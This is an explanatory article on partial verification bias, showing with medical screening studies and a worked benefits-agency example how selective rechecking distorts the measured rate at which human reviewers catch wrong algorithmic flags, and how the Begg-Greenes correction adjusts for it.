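# Partial verification bias and the measurement of errors missed by human reviewers

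## How human review of an algorithm resembles a diagnostic test

Partial verification bias is an error in the measured accuracy of a test. It arises when only some of the people tested get a second, more reliable check, and the test result influences who gets it. Screening for prostate cancer is a typical case. A blood test measures prostate specific antigen (PSA), and doctors recommend a biopsy mainly to men with a high reading. According to *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014), investigators in the Prostate Cancer Prevention Study recommended a biopsy only if the reading was above 4.0 ng/ml or a rectal examination was abnormal. Under a rule like that, a man with a reading of 3 ng/ml and a normal examination is not recommended a biopsy. If he has a tumour, nobody finds it at that stage, and he is counted with the other men who tested negative.

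People whom an algorithm flags can end up in the same position. Suppose a benefits agency runs a program that compares claimants' declared income with tax records and flags anyone who seems to have received too much. A caseworker reviews each flag and either rejects it or lets it stand. If the caseworker lets a wrong flag stand, the claimant gets a debt notice, and nobody opens the file again unless the claimant objects. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, came close to this. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, describes the case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Many of the Australian employees formally responsible for checking the automated debt notices processed them without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy.

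A hospital that biopsies only patients who test positive learns a good deal about them but very little about patients who test negative. An agency has the same problem if it audits only the flags its reviewers reject, because it learns little about the rest. Any error rate it calculates from the audited files alone will be wrong, sometimes by a wide margin.

Medical researchers have written about this problem for nearly fifty years. Alonzo traces the name "work-up bias" to Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) and "verification bias" to Begg and Greenes (1983), who also devised the first correction for it. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found that 26% had the bias without their investigators recognising it. Reid, Lachs and Feinstein later reviewed 112 studies in major medical journals and found it in 54%. The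 word "partial" distinguishes this bias from differential verification bias, in which everyone gets a second check but some people get a weaker kind.

### Why the question comes up for human review

Lawmakers rely heavily on human review as a safeguard. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", and organisations usually avoid that restriction by involving a person in the decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world that call for human oversight and concluded that most of the research goes against them. People tend to defer to automated advice, and when they override it they often make decisions worse. Police in London judged the matches of a live face-recognition system to be correct at three times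 the actual rate. Judges in several US jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. Green also cites a contrary result from Allegheny County, where staff who used a child-welfare screening tool overrode many of its errors.

Green warns that human review can create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a poor algorithm, point to the person who signs off on its output, and escape the scrutiny it would otherwise face. That argument depends on reviewers letting many errors through. Much of the evidence for this comes from experiments and a handful of well-studied systems. It gives good reason to doubt human review in general, but an agency can't use it to work out how many wrong flags its own reviewers let stand last year.

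The EDPS describes oversight as "meaningful" if the person's involvement improves the quality of the decisions, and "effective" if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. On either definition, whether a review process works is a question of fact, so the EDPS calls for standard metrics to show whether human involvement really detects and corrects errors. For people who review flags, the most basic such metric is the share of wrong flags they catch, which corresponds to the sensitivity of a medical test.

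### The two-by-two table and its missing column

The standard vocabulary comes from *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy. The *index test* is the test under evaluation. The *reference standard* is the best available method, such as a biopsy, for establishing whether the patient has the condition. Doctors often call it the gold standard, although strictly the term means an error-free reference standard.

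Alonzo gives an invented study of 1,000 patients in which every one of them gets the reference standard. Write T for the result of the index test (1 if positive, 0 if negative) and D for the truth according to the reference standard (1 if the patient has the disease, 0 if not). The patients then fall into four groups:

| | Diseased (D = 1) | Healthy (D = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive (T = 1) | 80 | 90 | 170 |
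| Test negative (T = 0) | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of diseased patients who test positive, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of healthy patients who test negative, here 810 out of 900, or 90%. These are written P(T = 1 | D = 1) and P(T = 0 | D = 0), where the bar means "given that". The *predictive values* start from the test result instead of the disease. The positive predictive value, P(D = 1 | T = 1), is the share of positive results that are right, here 80 out of 170, or 47%. It is this low because healthy patients outnumber diseased ones nine to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many false positives. The negative predictive value, P(D = 0 | T = 0), is the share of negative results that are right, here 810 out of 830, or 98%.

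Sensitivity and specificity are calculated down the columns of the table, and predictive values across the rows. This matters when only some patients are checked, because a predictive value can be calculated from patients with the same test result, while sensitivity requires the total of the first column, which includes all the diseased patients, even the 20 whom the test missed.

In real studies those 20 are the hardest to find. de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, give several reasons. When surgeons use a PET scan to look for spread of a cancer of the oesophagus, they can biopsy a bright spot, but a clear scan shows them no spot to biopsy. For a suspected clot in the lung, the best check is angiography, an invasive X-ray of the blood vessels, and doctors now consider it unethical to perform it on low-risk patients. Other patients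 go unchecked because of cost, because they refuse, or for no known reason. In one prostate study, 145 of 1,000 men met the criterion for the reference standard, but 54 of them never had it.

The table therefore needs another column. Write V for whether the patient was rechecked (1 if yes, 0 if no). *Recheck* and *verification* mean the same thing here, the use of the reference standard on a case after the index test. D is known only where V = 1. The usual letters for the counts, which Alonzo uses, are these:

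| | Rechecked, diseased (V = 1, D = 1) | Rechecked, healthy (V = 1, D = 0) | Not rechecked (V = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive (T = 1) | s₁ | r₁ | u₁ | n₁ |
| Test negative (T = 0) | s₀ | r₀ | u₀ | n₀ |

A large study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism gives an idea of the size of u₀. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, 131 patients had a normal or near-normal scan, and only 57 of them went on to angiography. If angiography is the recheck, the other 74 belong in the third column. An *uncorrected estimate* drops the third column and treats the rechecked patients as if they were all the patients.

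Whether we can do better depends on why the values are missing. Statisticians have standard names for the possible reasons, and *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) applies them to this problem.

Data are *missing completely at random* if every patient has the same chance of a recheck, regardless of their test result or true condition. A hospital would produce such data if it biopsied every tenth man regardless of his PSA. The study might be smaller than the hospital would like, but it would have no verification bias.

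Data are *missing at random* if the chance of a recheck depends only on things in the record. These include the test result and perhaps other characteristics such as age or symptoms, for which the usual letter is X. Among patients alike in all recorded respects, the truth makes no further difference:

P(V = 1 | T, X, D) = P(V = 1 | T, X).

The term "missing at random" is misleading, because the checks can be very selective. Suppose doctors biopsy every man with a high PSA and choose one in ten of the others by lottery. Men with a high PSA are ten times as likely to have a biopsy, but the data are still missing at random because a man's chance of a biopsy depends only on his PSA.

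Data are *missing not at random* if a patient's true condition affects the chance of a recheck even among patients with identical records. Suppose a doctor orders an angiogram because a patient looks unwell, but doesn't record why. Sick people look unwell more often than healthy people do, so the patients the doctor didn't send are healthier, as a group, than the rechecked patients with the same record. de Groot and colleagues point out that nobody can test for this with the data at hand, because the record lacks the information that determined who was rechecked.

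### The reviewer as the index test

Statisticians were measuring the sensitivity and specificity of human judgement long before there were algorithms to oversee. Yerushalmy (1947), in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, set out to compare the sensitivity and specificity of four X-ray techniques for finding tuberculosis. Five specialists read chest films from more than 1,200 people, but inconsistent readings complicated the comparison. On the standard large films, one reader identified 50 positive cases and another identified 100. One reader went through the large films twice, and on the first reading he missed 22% of the cases he called positive on the second. Some of the errors that appeared to come from the X-ray techniques were therefore made by the readers.

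A police officer's judgement can also be an index test that is only partially checked. US police officers use a set procedure to judge whether someone is under the influence of drugs, and toxicology can confirm or refute the judgement. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* is a critique of three studies behind that procedure. In two of them, only people whom the officers had judged to be impaired got a toxicology test, so the studies could not count the impaired people whom the officers had cleared.

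When a person reviews algorithmic flags, the reviewer's decision corresponds to the index test, and an expert's re-examination of the file corresponds to the biopsy.

| | In the clinic | In human review |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | The test is positive | The reviewer rejects the flag (an *overturned flag*) |
| T = 0 | The test is negative | The reviewer lets the flag stand (an *upheld flag*) |
| D = 1 | The patient has the disease | The case should not have been flagged (a *wrong flag*) |
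| D = 0 | The patient is healthy | The flag was correct |
| V = 1 | The patient gets the reference standard | Someone rechecks the case |
| Sensitivity | Share of diseased patients who test positive | Share of wrong flags that reviewers overturn |
| Specificity | Share of healthy patients who test negative | Share of correct flags that reviewers uphold |
| Positive predictive value | Share of positive results that are right | Share of overturned flags that were wrong flags |
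| Negative predictive value | Share of negative results that are right | Share of upheld flags that were correct |

The reviewer's job is to find the algorithm's mistakes, so the "disease" is a wrong flag. A "positive" is a decision to overturn the flag, which is good news for the flagged person. The flag itself may look like a positive result, but it does not count as one here. A wrong flag that the reviewer upholds is a *missed error*, and it corresponds to the man with the undetected tumour.

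When researchers know the truth for every case, they can fill in the whole table. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment with 2,784 online workers in *Bias in the Loop*. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each beside a figure attributed to an AI, and judged whether the figure matched the table. The researchers had planted the errors and had expert answers for all ten tables, so V = 1 throughout. They measured "undercorrection", the share of incorrect figures that a worker accepted (one minus sensitivity), and "overcorrection", the share of correct figures that a worker rejected (one minus specificity).

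The workers caught 82% of simple slips, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules to spot. Bossuyt and colleagues warn that the sensitivity and specificity of medical tests similarly change with the setting and the mix of patients. A reviewer's sensitivity is, if anything, less stable. The EDPS notes that people grow less vigilant when errors are rare, so improving the algorithm could by itself make its reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain. A measured sensitivity therefore applies only to the reviewers, kinds of flag and period studied.

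### Two layers of unseen errors

Reviewers see only what the algorithm flags. Suppose the benefits agency pays 200,000 claims a year and its program flags 10,000 of them. Caseworkers never see the other 190,000, some of which will be overpayments the program missed. In this first layer, the algorithm is the index test, and the caseworker's check of its results is partial because it covers only the flagged claims.

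The second layer is within the 10,000 flags. The caseworker's decision, which served as the check in the first layer, is now the index test, and an expert's second look is the reference standard. Upheld flags tend not to get that second look.

Green uses two terms from automation research for how people go wrong in each layer. An omission error occurs when someone fails to act because the system gave no alert. A commission error occurs when someone follows the system's advice although it is wrong, as when a caseworker upholds a wrong flag.

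The algorithm and its reviewers have to be measured separately. Reviewers could catch every wrong flag while the program missed thousands of overpayments, and rechecking the flags would never reveal those misses. To find them, someone has to examine a sample of unflagged claims. The EDPS discusses roughly this kind of sampling, in which people review a representative subset of a system's outputs. It warns that the review comes after the decisions have taken effect, and that people outside the sample may suffer errors nobody notices. An agency can use a sample of all the system's outputs to measure how well the algorithm works, but to learn what its reviewers miss, it has to recheck flags that a reviewer has already upheld.

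### Which everyday records count as rechecks

Few agencies formally study their reviewers, but most have records that could serve as part of such a study. A record counts as a recheck if someone more reliable than the first reviewer examined the case after the decision and noted whether the flag was wrong.

Audits of overrides meet that description, but only for cases with T = 1. Overrides get audited because they contradict the system and the reviewer may have to justify them, whereas agreement creates no dispute. The EDPS gives an example from Poland, where public employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could override it, but some local managers discouraged or even forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Where only overrides draw scrutiny, the records will be detailed for overturned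 flags and sparse for upheld ones, and reviewers will have a reason to uphold flags.

Appeals, by contrast, usually come from people whose flag a reviewer upheld, so they reach some of the cases with T = 0. These cases are a skewed sample, though, because people who know that the flag is wrong have more reason to appeal. Green adds that many people lack both the means and the knowledge to ask for a review.

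A complaint alone is even weaker, because it shows only that somebody is unhappy. It becomes a recheck only if someone reopens the file and decides whether the flag was wrong. The same caution applies to the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person confirms or challenges the first one's decision. If the second person has no more skill or time than the first, the agency has two index tests and still lacks a reference standard.

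### An example with 10,000 flags

In a hypothetical year, the benefits agency's program flags 10,000 claims. Reviewers decide on every flag and overturn 800. A team of experts rechecks all 800 and finds that 640 of the flags were wrong, while the other 160 were correct and should have been upheld.

The reviewers uphold the remaining 9,200 flags. The experts recheck a random sample of 500 of these and find that 475 are correct and 25 are wrong. The 25 wrong flags are errors that the reviewers missed. Nobody rechecks the other 8,700.

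| | Rechecked, wrong flag (D = 1) | Rechecked, correct flag (D = 0) | Not rechecked (V = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overturned (T = 1) | 640 | 160 | 0 | 800 |
| Upheld (T = 0) | 25 | 475 | 8,700 | 9,200 |
| Total | 665 | 635 | 8,700 | 10,000 |

The example is simpler than real life because its experts make no mistakes and its data are missing at random. The data are missing at random because the chance of a recheck depends only on the reviewer's decision. It is 100% for an overturned flag and about 5.4% (500 in 9,200) for an upheld one. An agency that relied on appeals for its second row could not assume that its data were missing at random.

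The easiest figure for this agency to publish is its override rate, 8%. Regulators have given such figures some weight. Green cites guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office and from a European working party of data protection authorities that if people agree with an algorithm too often, their decisions should count as solely automated. Green objects that overrides are often mistakes. In the example, 160 of the 800 overrides were mistakes, and the agency could raise its rate well above 8% by overturning more correct flags, without catching any more errors.

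A low override rate is just as hard to interpret. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS comments that such close agreement may reflect trust in the tool but also raises questions about how far the officers exercise their own judgement. Excellent officers would produce that figure if the system were right 95% of the time, but so would officers who accepted nearly every recommendation without scrutiny, however often the system was wrong. The override rate is calculated over all flags, whereas sensitivity is calculated over only the wrong ones, most of which may be in files that nobody has reopened. At the benefits agency, the override rate would be 8% whether the 8,700 unchecked flags contained twenty missed errors or two thousand.

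## How selective checking distorts error rates

Alonzo reuses the 1,000 invented patients to show what selective checking does. This time the hospital gives the reference standard to all 170 patients who test positive, but to only one in ten of the 830 who test negative. If that tenth is representative, it contains 2 of the 20 diseased patients whom the test missed and 81 of the 810 healthy patients who tested negative.

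| | Rechecked, diseased | Rechecked, healthy | Not rechecked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 80 | 90 | 0 | 170 |
| Test negative | 2 | 81 | 747 | 830 |
| Total | 82 | 171 | 747 | 1,000 |

Investigators who use only the rechecked patients will count 82 people with the disease, 80 of whom tested positive, and report a sensitivity of 98% instead of the true 80%. They will count 171 healthy people, 81 of whom tested negative, and report a specificity of 47% instead of the true 90%. They will also estimate that about a third of their patients have the disease (82 of 253), when the true share is a tenth.

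The test itself has not changed, but the data now omit 18 of the 20 diseased patients it missed while keeping all 80 it detected, so sensitivity looks too high. Among healthy patients, the data include all 90 false alarms but omit most of the correct negatives, so specificity looks too low.

### A formula for the bias

The distortion follows a simple rule when sensitivity and specificity are written as odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a sensitivity of 80% is odds of 80 to 20, or 4. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a percentage, so odds of 4 become 4/5, or 80%.

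Let *a* be the chance that a patient with a positive result gets a recheck, and *b* the chance for a patient with a negative result. Assume for now that nothing except the test result affects who is rechecked. On average the rechecked group then contains *a* × 80 of the diseased patients who tested positive and *b* × 20 of those who tested negative. In the letters of the earlier table:

uncorrected odds of sensitivity = s₁/s₀ = (a × 80)/(b × 20) = (a/b) × true odds

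uncorrected odds of specificity = r₀/r₁ = (b × 810)/(a × 90) = (b/a) × true odds

In Alonzo's hospital, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.1, so *a/b* is 10. Selective checking therefore multiplies the true odds of sensitivity by 10, from 4 to 40, so the apparent sensitivity is 40/41, or 98%. It divides the true odds of specificity by 10, from 9 (810 to 90) to 0.9, so the apparent specificity is 0.9/1.9, or 47%.

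Only the ratio of *a* to *b* matters, and there is no bias if the two are equal. A ratio of ten is plausible. Alonzo cites a study of stress echocardiography, an ultrasound test for heart disease, in which 62.5% of patients with a positive result had their arteries X-rayed, compared with 6.9% of those with a negative result, a ratio of about nine.

Because the bias multiplies the odds, it raises the apparent sensitivity of poor tests more than that of good ones. A test with a sensitivity of 95% can gain at most five percentage points. A coin toss has a sensitivity and specificity of 50%, but with a ratio of ten it would appear to detect 91% of disease. Its apparent specificity would be 9%, so a reader who looks at both numbers should notice the problem.

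The ratio falls below one when negatives are more likely to be rechecked than positives, which makes sensitivity look too low and specificity too high. At the opposite extreme, no negatives are rechecked and *b* is zero. The Catalog of Bias entry *Partial reference bias* gives the example of a study of PET scans for lung nodules in which only patients with a positive scan could have a biopsy. Every rechecked patient in such a study has a positive scan, so the uncorrected sensitivity is 100% and the uncorrected specificity is zero, however accurate the scan is.

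### Why predictive values survive, and when they don't

Alonzo's selective checks don't change the predictive values. The positive predictive value is still 80 out of 170, or 47%. The negative predictive value is 81 out of 83, or 98%, the same as the 810 out of 830 in the full data. Each predictive value uses only patients with the same test result, and within each of those groups the hospital rechecked diseased and healthy patients at the same rate. Rechecking only some of a group therefore doesn't change the proportion who have the disease.

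The predictive values are biased too when something other than the result influences who is rechecked. De Groot and colleagues point out that other information about the patient often influences that decision.

Suppose that 100 of the 830 people with a negative result have symptoms, and that these 100 include 15 of the 20 whom the test missed. Doctors sensibly recheck all 100, along with a fifth of the other 730, which adds 146 people, one of whom has the disease. Of the 246 people rechecked, 16 have the disease, so the error rate among them is 6.5%, compared with 2.4% among all 830.

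The uncorrected sensitivity has improved to 80 out of 96, or 83%. This is close to the true 80% because the doctors guessed well which patients the test had missed, and found 16 of the 20. Specificity is still far from its true value, at 72%. So there is no general rule for which figures an investigator can trust. de Groot and colleagues say that the size and direction of the bias depend on how selective the checks are, how many patients go unchecked, and how those patients divide between positive and negative results.

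An agency's auditors might reopen upheld flags mainly when the debt is large or the claimant has complained. If those flags are wrong more often than the rest, the auditors will overestimate the share of all upheld flags that are wrong. As long as the agency records the reason for each recheck, the data are still missing at random, and the agency can at least work out the share separately for each kind of case.

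### What the benefits agency would report

The experts in the running example found that 665 of the 1,300 flags they rechecked were wrong. Reviewers had overturned 640 of those 665, so the uncorrected sensitivity is 640/665, or 96%. The experts found the other 635 flags correct. Reviewers had upheld 475 of these, so the uncorrected specificity is 475/635, or 75%.

A manager who read those two numbers would wrongly conclude that the reviewers catch almost every mistake and are, if anything, too eager to overturn. An overturned flag was 18.4 times as likely to be rechecked as an upheld one (800 out of 800, against 500 out of 9,200). By the formula, the odds of sensitivity are therefore too high by that factor. Correcting for this gives a sensitivity of about 58% and a specificity of about 98%.

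The predictive values are sound because the experts chose the 500 at random. They found that 80% of the overturned flags were wrong and 95% of the rechecked upheld flags were correct. The agency could publish the 95% figure in good faith, but it doesn't measure how likely the reviewer is to notice a wrong flag, which is what a wrongly flagged claimant wants to know. It is an average over everyone whose flag was upheld, most of whom were flagged correctly.

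The uncorrected 96% is worth little, because the same pattern of rechecks would inflate the catch rate even if the reviewers chose at random. If they overturned 800 flags by lottery, without opening a file, they would on average catch 8% of the wrong flags. But 800 of the 1,300 rechecked flags would be overturned ones, and since a lottery is unrelated to whether a flag is wrong, overturned flags would on average make up the same share of the wrong flags found by rechecking. The lottery would therefore appear to catch 62% of wrong flags.

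The office's apparent performance depends heavily on how many upheld flags it reopens. Throughout the table below, the reviewers and their decisions stay the same, the experts recheck all 800 overturned flags, and 5% of the upheld flags they reopen turn out to be wrong.

| Upheld flags rechecked | Missed errors found | Uncorrected sensitivity | Uncorrected specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,600 | 230 | 74% | 96% |
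| 1,000 | 50 | 93% | 86% |
| 500 | 25 | 96% | 75% |
| 100 | 5 | 99% | 37% |

If an office cuts its audit budget every year, its reviewers will appear to get better every year at catching wrong flags. Selective checking can also reverse the ranking of two offices. Suppose both offices recheck every overturned flag. In the first, reviewers catch 80% of wrong flags and auditors reopen 50% of upheld flags. In the second, reviewers catch 40% and auditors reopen 1%. The first office will report an uncorrected sensitivity of 89% and the second 99%. If head office rewards high scores, it will reward the office that audits a smaller share of its upheld flags.

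The falling specificity in the last column is a useful warning, but it disappears if an office makes the common assumption that any upheld flag nobody reopened was correct. In the running example, this adds 8,700 flags to the 475 that the experts confirmed and raises specificity to 98%. None of the missed errors among the 8,700 are counted, so sensitivity stays at 96% and both figures look excellent.

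Records that come mostly from appeals would bias the estimate in the opposite direction. An agency that rarely audited its overrides would have many rechecks of upheld flags (T = 0) and few of overrides (T = 1), so its reviewers would appear to catch hardly any wrong flags even if they were quite good at it. The formula doesn't give the exact size of this error, because appeals are a skewed sample of the upheld flags.

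### PSA screening before and after adjustment

The best-known attempt to correct the bias in a large screening programme concerns PSA. Rinaa Punglia and colleagues re-examined the records of 6,691 men who had joined a screening study in St. Louis between 1995 and 2001 (Karr 2003, *Lowdown on PSA levels*). Only 705 of them (11%) had a biopsy, because their PSA was above 2.6 ng/ml, a rectal examination was suspicious, or both. Karr writes that the test looked almost perfectly sensitive because so few men with low readings had biopsies.

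Punglia's team used data from the 705 biopsied men to model how the chance of a cancer diagnosis varied with PSA, age, race, family history and rectal examination result. They then used the model to estimate the probability of cancer for each man who had not had a biopsy. In effect, they simulated a study in which all 6,691 men had a biopsy.

After this adjustment, the usual cut-off of 4.1 ng/ml appeared to miss 82% of cancers in men under 60 (a sensitivity of 18%) and 65% in older men (a sensitivity of 35%). *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level* gives a sensitivity of 20.5% at the same cut-off, based on a trial that also recommended biopsies to men with normal readings, so the adjusted figures are not implausibly low.

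The adjustment made PSA look like a better test overall, even though it sharply lowered the test's estimated sensitivity. Doctors can set the PSA cut-off wherever they like, so statisticians judge the test across all cut-offs. They plot its sensitivity against its rate of false alarms and measure the area under the resulting curve, known as the ROC curve. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen man with cancer has a higher reading than a randomly chosen man without it. It is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. In Punglia's analysis, the adjustment raised the area from 0.69 to 0.86 for men under 60, and from 0.62 to 0.72 for men of 60 and over.

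The reason is that many of the biopsied men without cancer had been biopsied because their PSA was high. The unadjusted data largely left out healthy men with very low readings, who are the easiest to distinguish from cancer patients by PSA. According to Alonzo, leaving out unverified patients can inflate both sensitivity and the false-alarm rate at every cut-off, and so lower the curve, although some patterns of checking raise it instead.

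The reliability of the adjusted numbers depends on whether the model included everything that led doctors to order a biopsy. Punglia and colleagues conceded that other variables might have predicted both the biopsy and the cancer, and called this a problem with retrospective studies. In an accompanying editorial, Fritz Schröder and Ries Kranse accepted that uncorrected figures for PSA can mislead, but objected to the proposal to lower the cut-off, particularly for younger men, to 2.6 ng/ml. A lower cut-off would find more cancers, but some of those would never have done any harm. They wanted randomised trials to show that screening reduced deaths before anyone changed the cut-off.

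### Looking for the bias across published studies

Two groups of researchers have compared studies that have partial verification with studies of the same test that don't, and found very little difference in the reported results. If partial verification distorts accuracy this much, the difference should be larger.

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, examined 184 studies of 218 tests. They summarised each test's accuracy as a diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in diseased patients divided by the odds in healthy ones. They then calculated a relative odds ratio, which shows how much higher or lower this figure was, on average, in studies with a given flaw than in studies without it. For partial verification, the relative odds ratio was 1.0 (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 1.3), meaning no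 average difference.

Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) repeated the analysis on 487 other studies from 31 meta-analyses. Their estimate for partial verification was 1.1, with an interval from 0.7 to 1.7. Because only 34 of the 487 studies had partial verification, the result is compatible with no effect or with a fairly large one in either direction.

Neither result is reassuring, because selective checking leaves the diagnostic odds ratio unchanged. This ratio is the odds of sensitivity multiplied by the odds of specificity. Selective checking multiplies the first by a/b and the second by b/a, so the two factors cancel. For Alonzo's patients, the odds ratio is 4 × 9 = 36 with complete checks and 40 × 0.9 = 36 with selective ones, even though selective checking makes both sensitivity and specificity badly wrong. Rutjes and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for their null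 result and recommend that future work look at sensitivity and specificity separately.

The cancellation is exact only if checks depend on the test result alone. In the variation where doctors recheck everyone with symptoms, the odds ratio falls from 36 to about 13. Other patterns of checking would raise it. An average over many studies mixes these effects, so it can be near 1 even if few of the studies are free of bias.

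Some partial verification may also be invisible in published reports. Only 7% of the studies in the 2006 analysis had it, compared with 26% and 54% in the earlier surveys of the medical literature. Rutjes and colleagues mention that researchers who plan a study after the tests have been done may struggle to identify patients whose test results were never verified. A study that starts from a list of biopsied patients will seem to have verified everyone. An agency could make the same mistake by giving an evaluator its audited cases without the number of unaudited flags.

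Research aimed directly at such biases has found clearer effects. Whiting and colleagues (2013), in *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation in diagnostic test accuracy studies*, reviewed studies of any design whose main purpose was to examine what distorts accuracy estimates. They found consistent evidence that partial verification, among several other flaws, affects these estimates, generally sensitivity more than specificity.

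## The Begg–Greenes correction

When people are selected for checking by test result alone, the predictive values remain unbiased. *Assessment of diagnostic tests when disease verification is subject to selection bias* (Begg and Greenes, 1983) uses these values to correct sensitivity and specificity. The investigator applies the share of rechecked negatives who have the disease to all the negatives, does the same for the positives, and calculates sensitivity and specificity from the completed table. In Alonzo's invented hospital, 2 of the 83 rechecked negatives had the disease. The same share of all 830 negatives is 20 people, so the corrected sensitivity is 80 out of 100, which is the true value.

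### Deriving the formulas

Start from the definition of sensitivity:

P(T = 1 | D = 1) = P(T = 1, D = 1) / P(D = 1)

Write q₁ for the share of positives who have the disease, P(D = 1 | T = 1), and q₀ for the same share among negatives, P(D = 1 | T = 0). The top of the fraction is the share of all patients who test positive and have the disease, which equals q₁ times P(T = 1). The bottom is the share of all patients who have the disease, so it is the same product plus the matching one for people who test negative. This gives Bayes' theorem:

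sensitivity = q₁P(T = 1) / [q₁P(T = 1) + q₀P(T = 0)]

Every patient took the index test, so P(T = 1) is simply n₁/n and P(T = 0) is n₀/n, where n is the total number of patients. The shares q₁ and q₀ involve D, which the investigator knows only for rechecked patients. The missing-at-random assumption enters at this step. If the truth makes no difference to the chance of a recheck among patients with the same result, then

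P(D = 1 | T) = P(D = 1 | T, V = 1).

In other words, among patients with the same test result, the disease is as common in those whom doctors rechecked as in those whom they didn't. The investigator can therefore use s₁/(s₁ + r₁) for q₁ and s₀/(s₀ + r₀) for q₀. The n cancels, which leaves

sensitivity = [n₁s₁/(s₁ + r₁)] / [n₁s₁/(s₁ + r₁) + n₀s₀/(s₀ + r₀)]

specificity = [n₀r₀/(s₀ + r₀)] / [n₀r₀/(s₀ + r₀) + n₁r₁/(s₁ + r₁)]

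Each term is an estimated number of patients. For example, n₀s₀/(s₀ + r₀) estimates how many of the patients who tested negative have the disease. The result is the same as dividing the uncorrected odds of sensitivity by a/b, the ratio of the two recheck rates.

The correction works well on simulated data that satisfy the assumption. In *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling*, Arifin and Yusof (2022) rechecked 80% of simulated positives and 40% of negatives. In samples of 1,000 patients, the corrected figures were on average very close to the true ones.

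A single estimate can still be far off by chance. The tutorial by Arifin and Yusof gives the variance of the corrected sensitivity, here written Se:

variance = [Se(1 − Se)]² × [n/(n₀n₁) + r₁/(s₁(s₁ + r₁)) + r₀/(s₀(s₀ + r₀))]

A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. The three terms in the second bracket reflect uncertainty about the split between positive and negative results, the share of positives who have the disease, and the share of negatives who have it. The last term is often the largest, because s₀, the number of missed cases that the rechecks found, tends to be small. The formula for specificity is the same, with Sp in place of Se and with s and r swapped.

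### A heart test with a corrected sensitivity of 24%

The stress echocardiography study that Alonzo cites shows how much the correction can change the results. Iglesias-Garriz and colleagues (2005) gave the ultrasound test to 487 people who had come to an emergency room with chest pain. Only 78 of them then had angiography of the heart's arteries, the reference standard.

| | Rechecked, diseased | Rechecked, healthy | Not rechecked | Total |
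|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 43 | 7 | 30 | 80 |
| Test negative | 15 | 13 | 379 | 407 |

The uncorrected sensitivity is 43 out of 58, or 74%, and the uncorrected specificity is 13 out of 20, or 65%.

The correction applies the disease rate among patients who had an angiogram to all patients with the same test result. Of the 50 positives who had an angiogram, 43 (86%) had coronary disease, which implies about 69 cases among all 80 positives. Of the 28 negatives who had one, 15 (54%) had the disease, which implies about 218 cases among all 407 negatives. The corrected sensitivity is therefore 69 out of 287, or 24%, compared with about three-quarters before correction. The same steps give a specificity of 94%.

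The variance formula gives a 95% interval for sensitivity of 16% to 32%, but this accounts only for chance. A larger source of doubt is how doctors chose which 28 of the 407 people with a negative test would have an angiogram. Doctors don't usually order an invasive procedure after a clear scan unless something else worries them, such as the patient's symptoms or history. If they chose the 28 who looked sickest, the other 379 were healthier, and the correction overestimates the number of missed cases and makes sensitivity too low.

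The correction could overshoot by a long way. If one in ten of the other 379 had coronary disease, the sensitivity would be 57%. If only nine of them had it, the sensitivity would be 74%, and the uncorrected figure would have been right by accident. The specificity depends much less on how many of them had the disease. It would be 97% in either case, so the uncorrected 65% is almost certainly far too low.

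A much larger study suggests that the corrected sensitivity is too low. *Real-world performance and accuracy of stress echocardiography* describes the EVAREST study, which followed 5,131 patients from 31 UK hospitals through their health records. The study found a sensitivity of 95.4% and a specificity of 96.0% for predicting a cardiac outcome within six months. Since 19.3% of the scans were positive, those figures imply that only about 1% of patients with a negative scan had such an outcome. In the smaller study, by contrast, the correction implies that 54% of patients with a negative scan had coronary disease.

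The two studies measured slightly different outcomes. EVAREST counted deaths, acute heart problems and treatment as well as narrowed arteries found by angiography. A patient with a narrowed artery, a clear scan and six uneventful months could therefore count as healthy, which would make the test look better than it is. The patients may also have differed. But these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 1% and 54%, and selective referral is a likely reason for much of the rest.

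### The corrected figures for the benefits agency

The benefits agency is in a better position because its experts drew their 500 upheld flags at random, so nobody's worries about a file could affect whether it was sampled.

The experts found 25 wrong flags among the 500, or 5%. Applied to all 9,200 upheld flags, this gives 460 missed errors, of which 435 are in files that nobody has reopened. The overturned flags need no adjustment because the experts rechecked all 800. The completed table is:

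| | Wrong flag | Correct flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overturned | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Upheld | 460 | 8,740 | 9,200 |
| Total | 1,100 | 8,900 | 10,000 |

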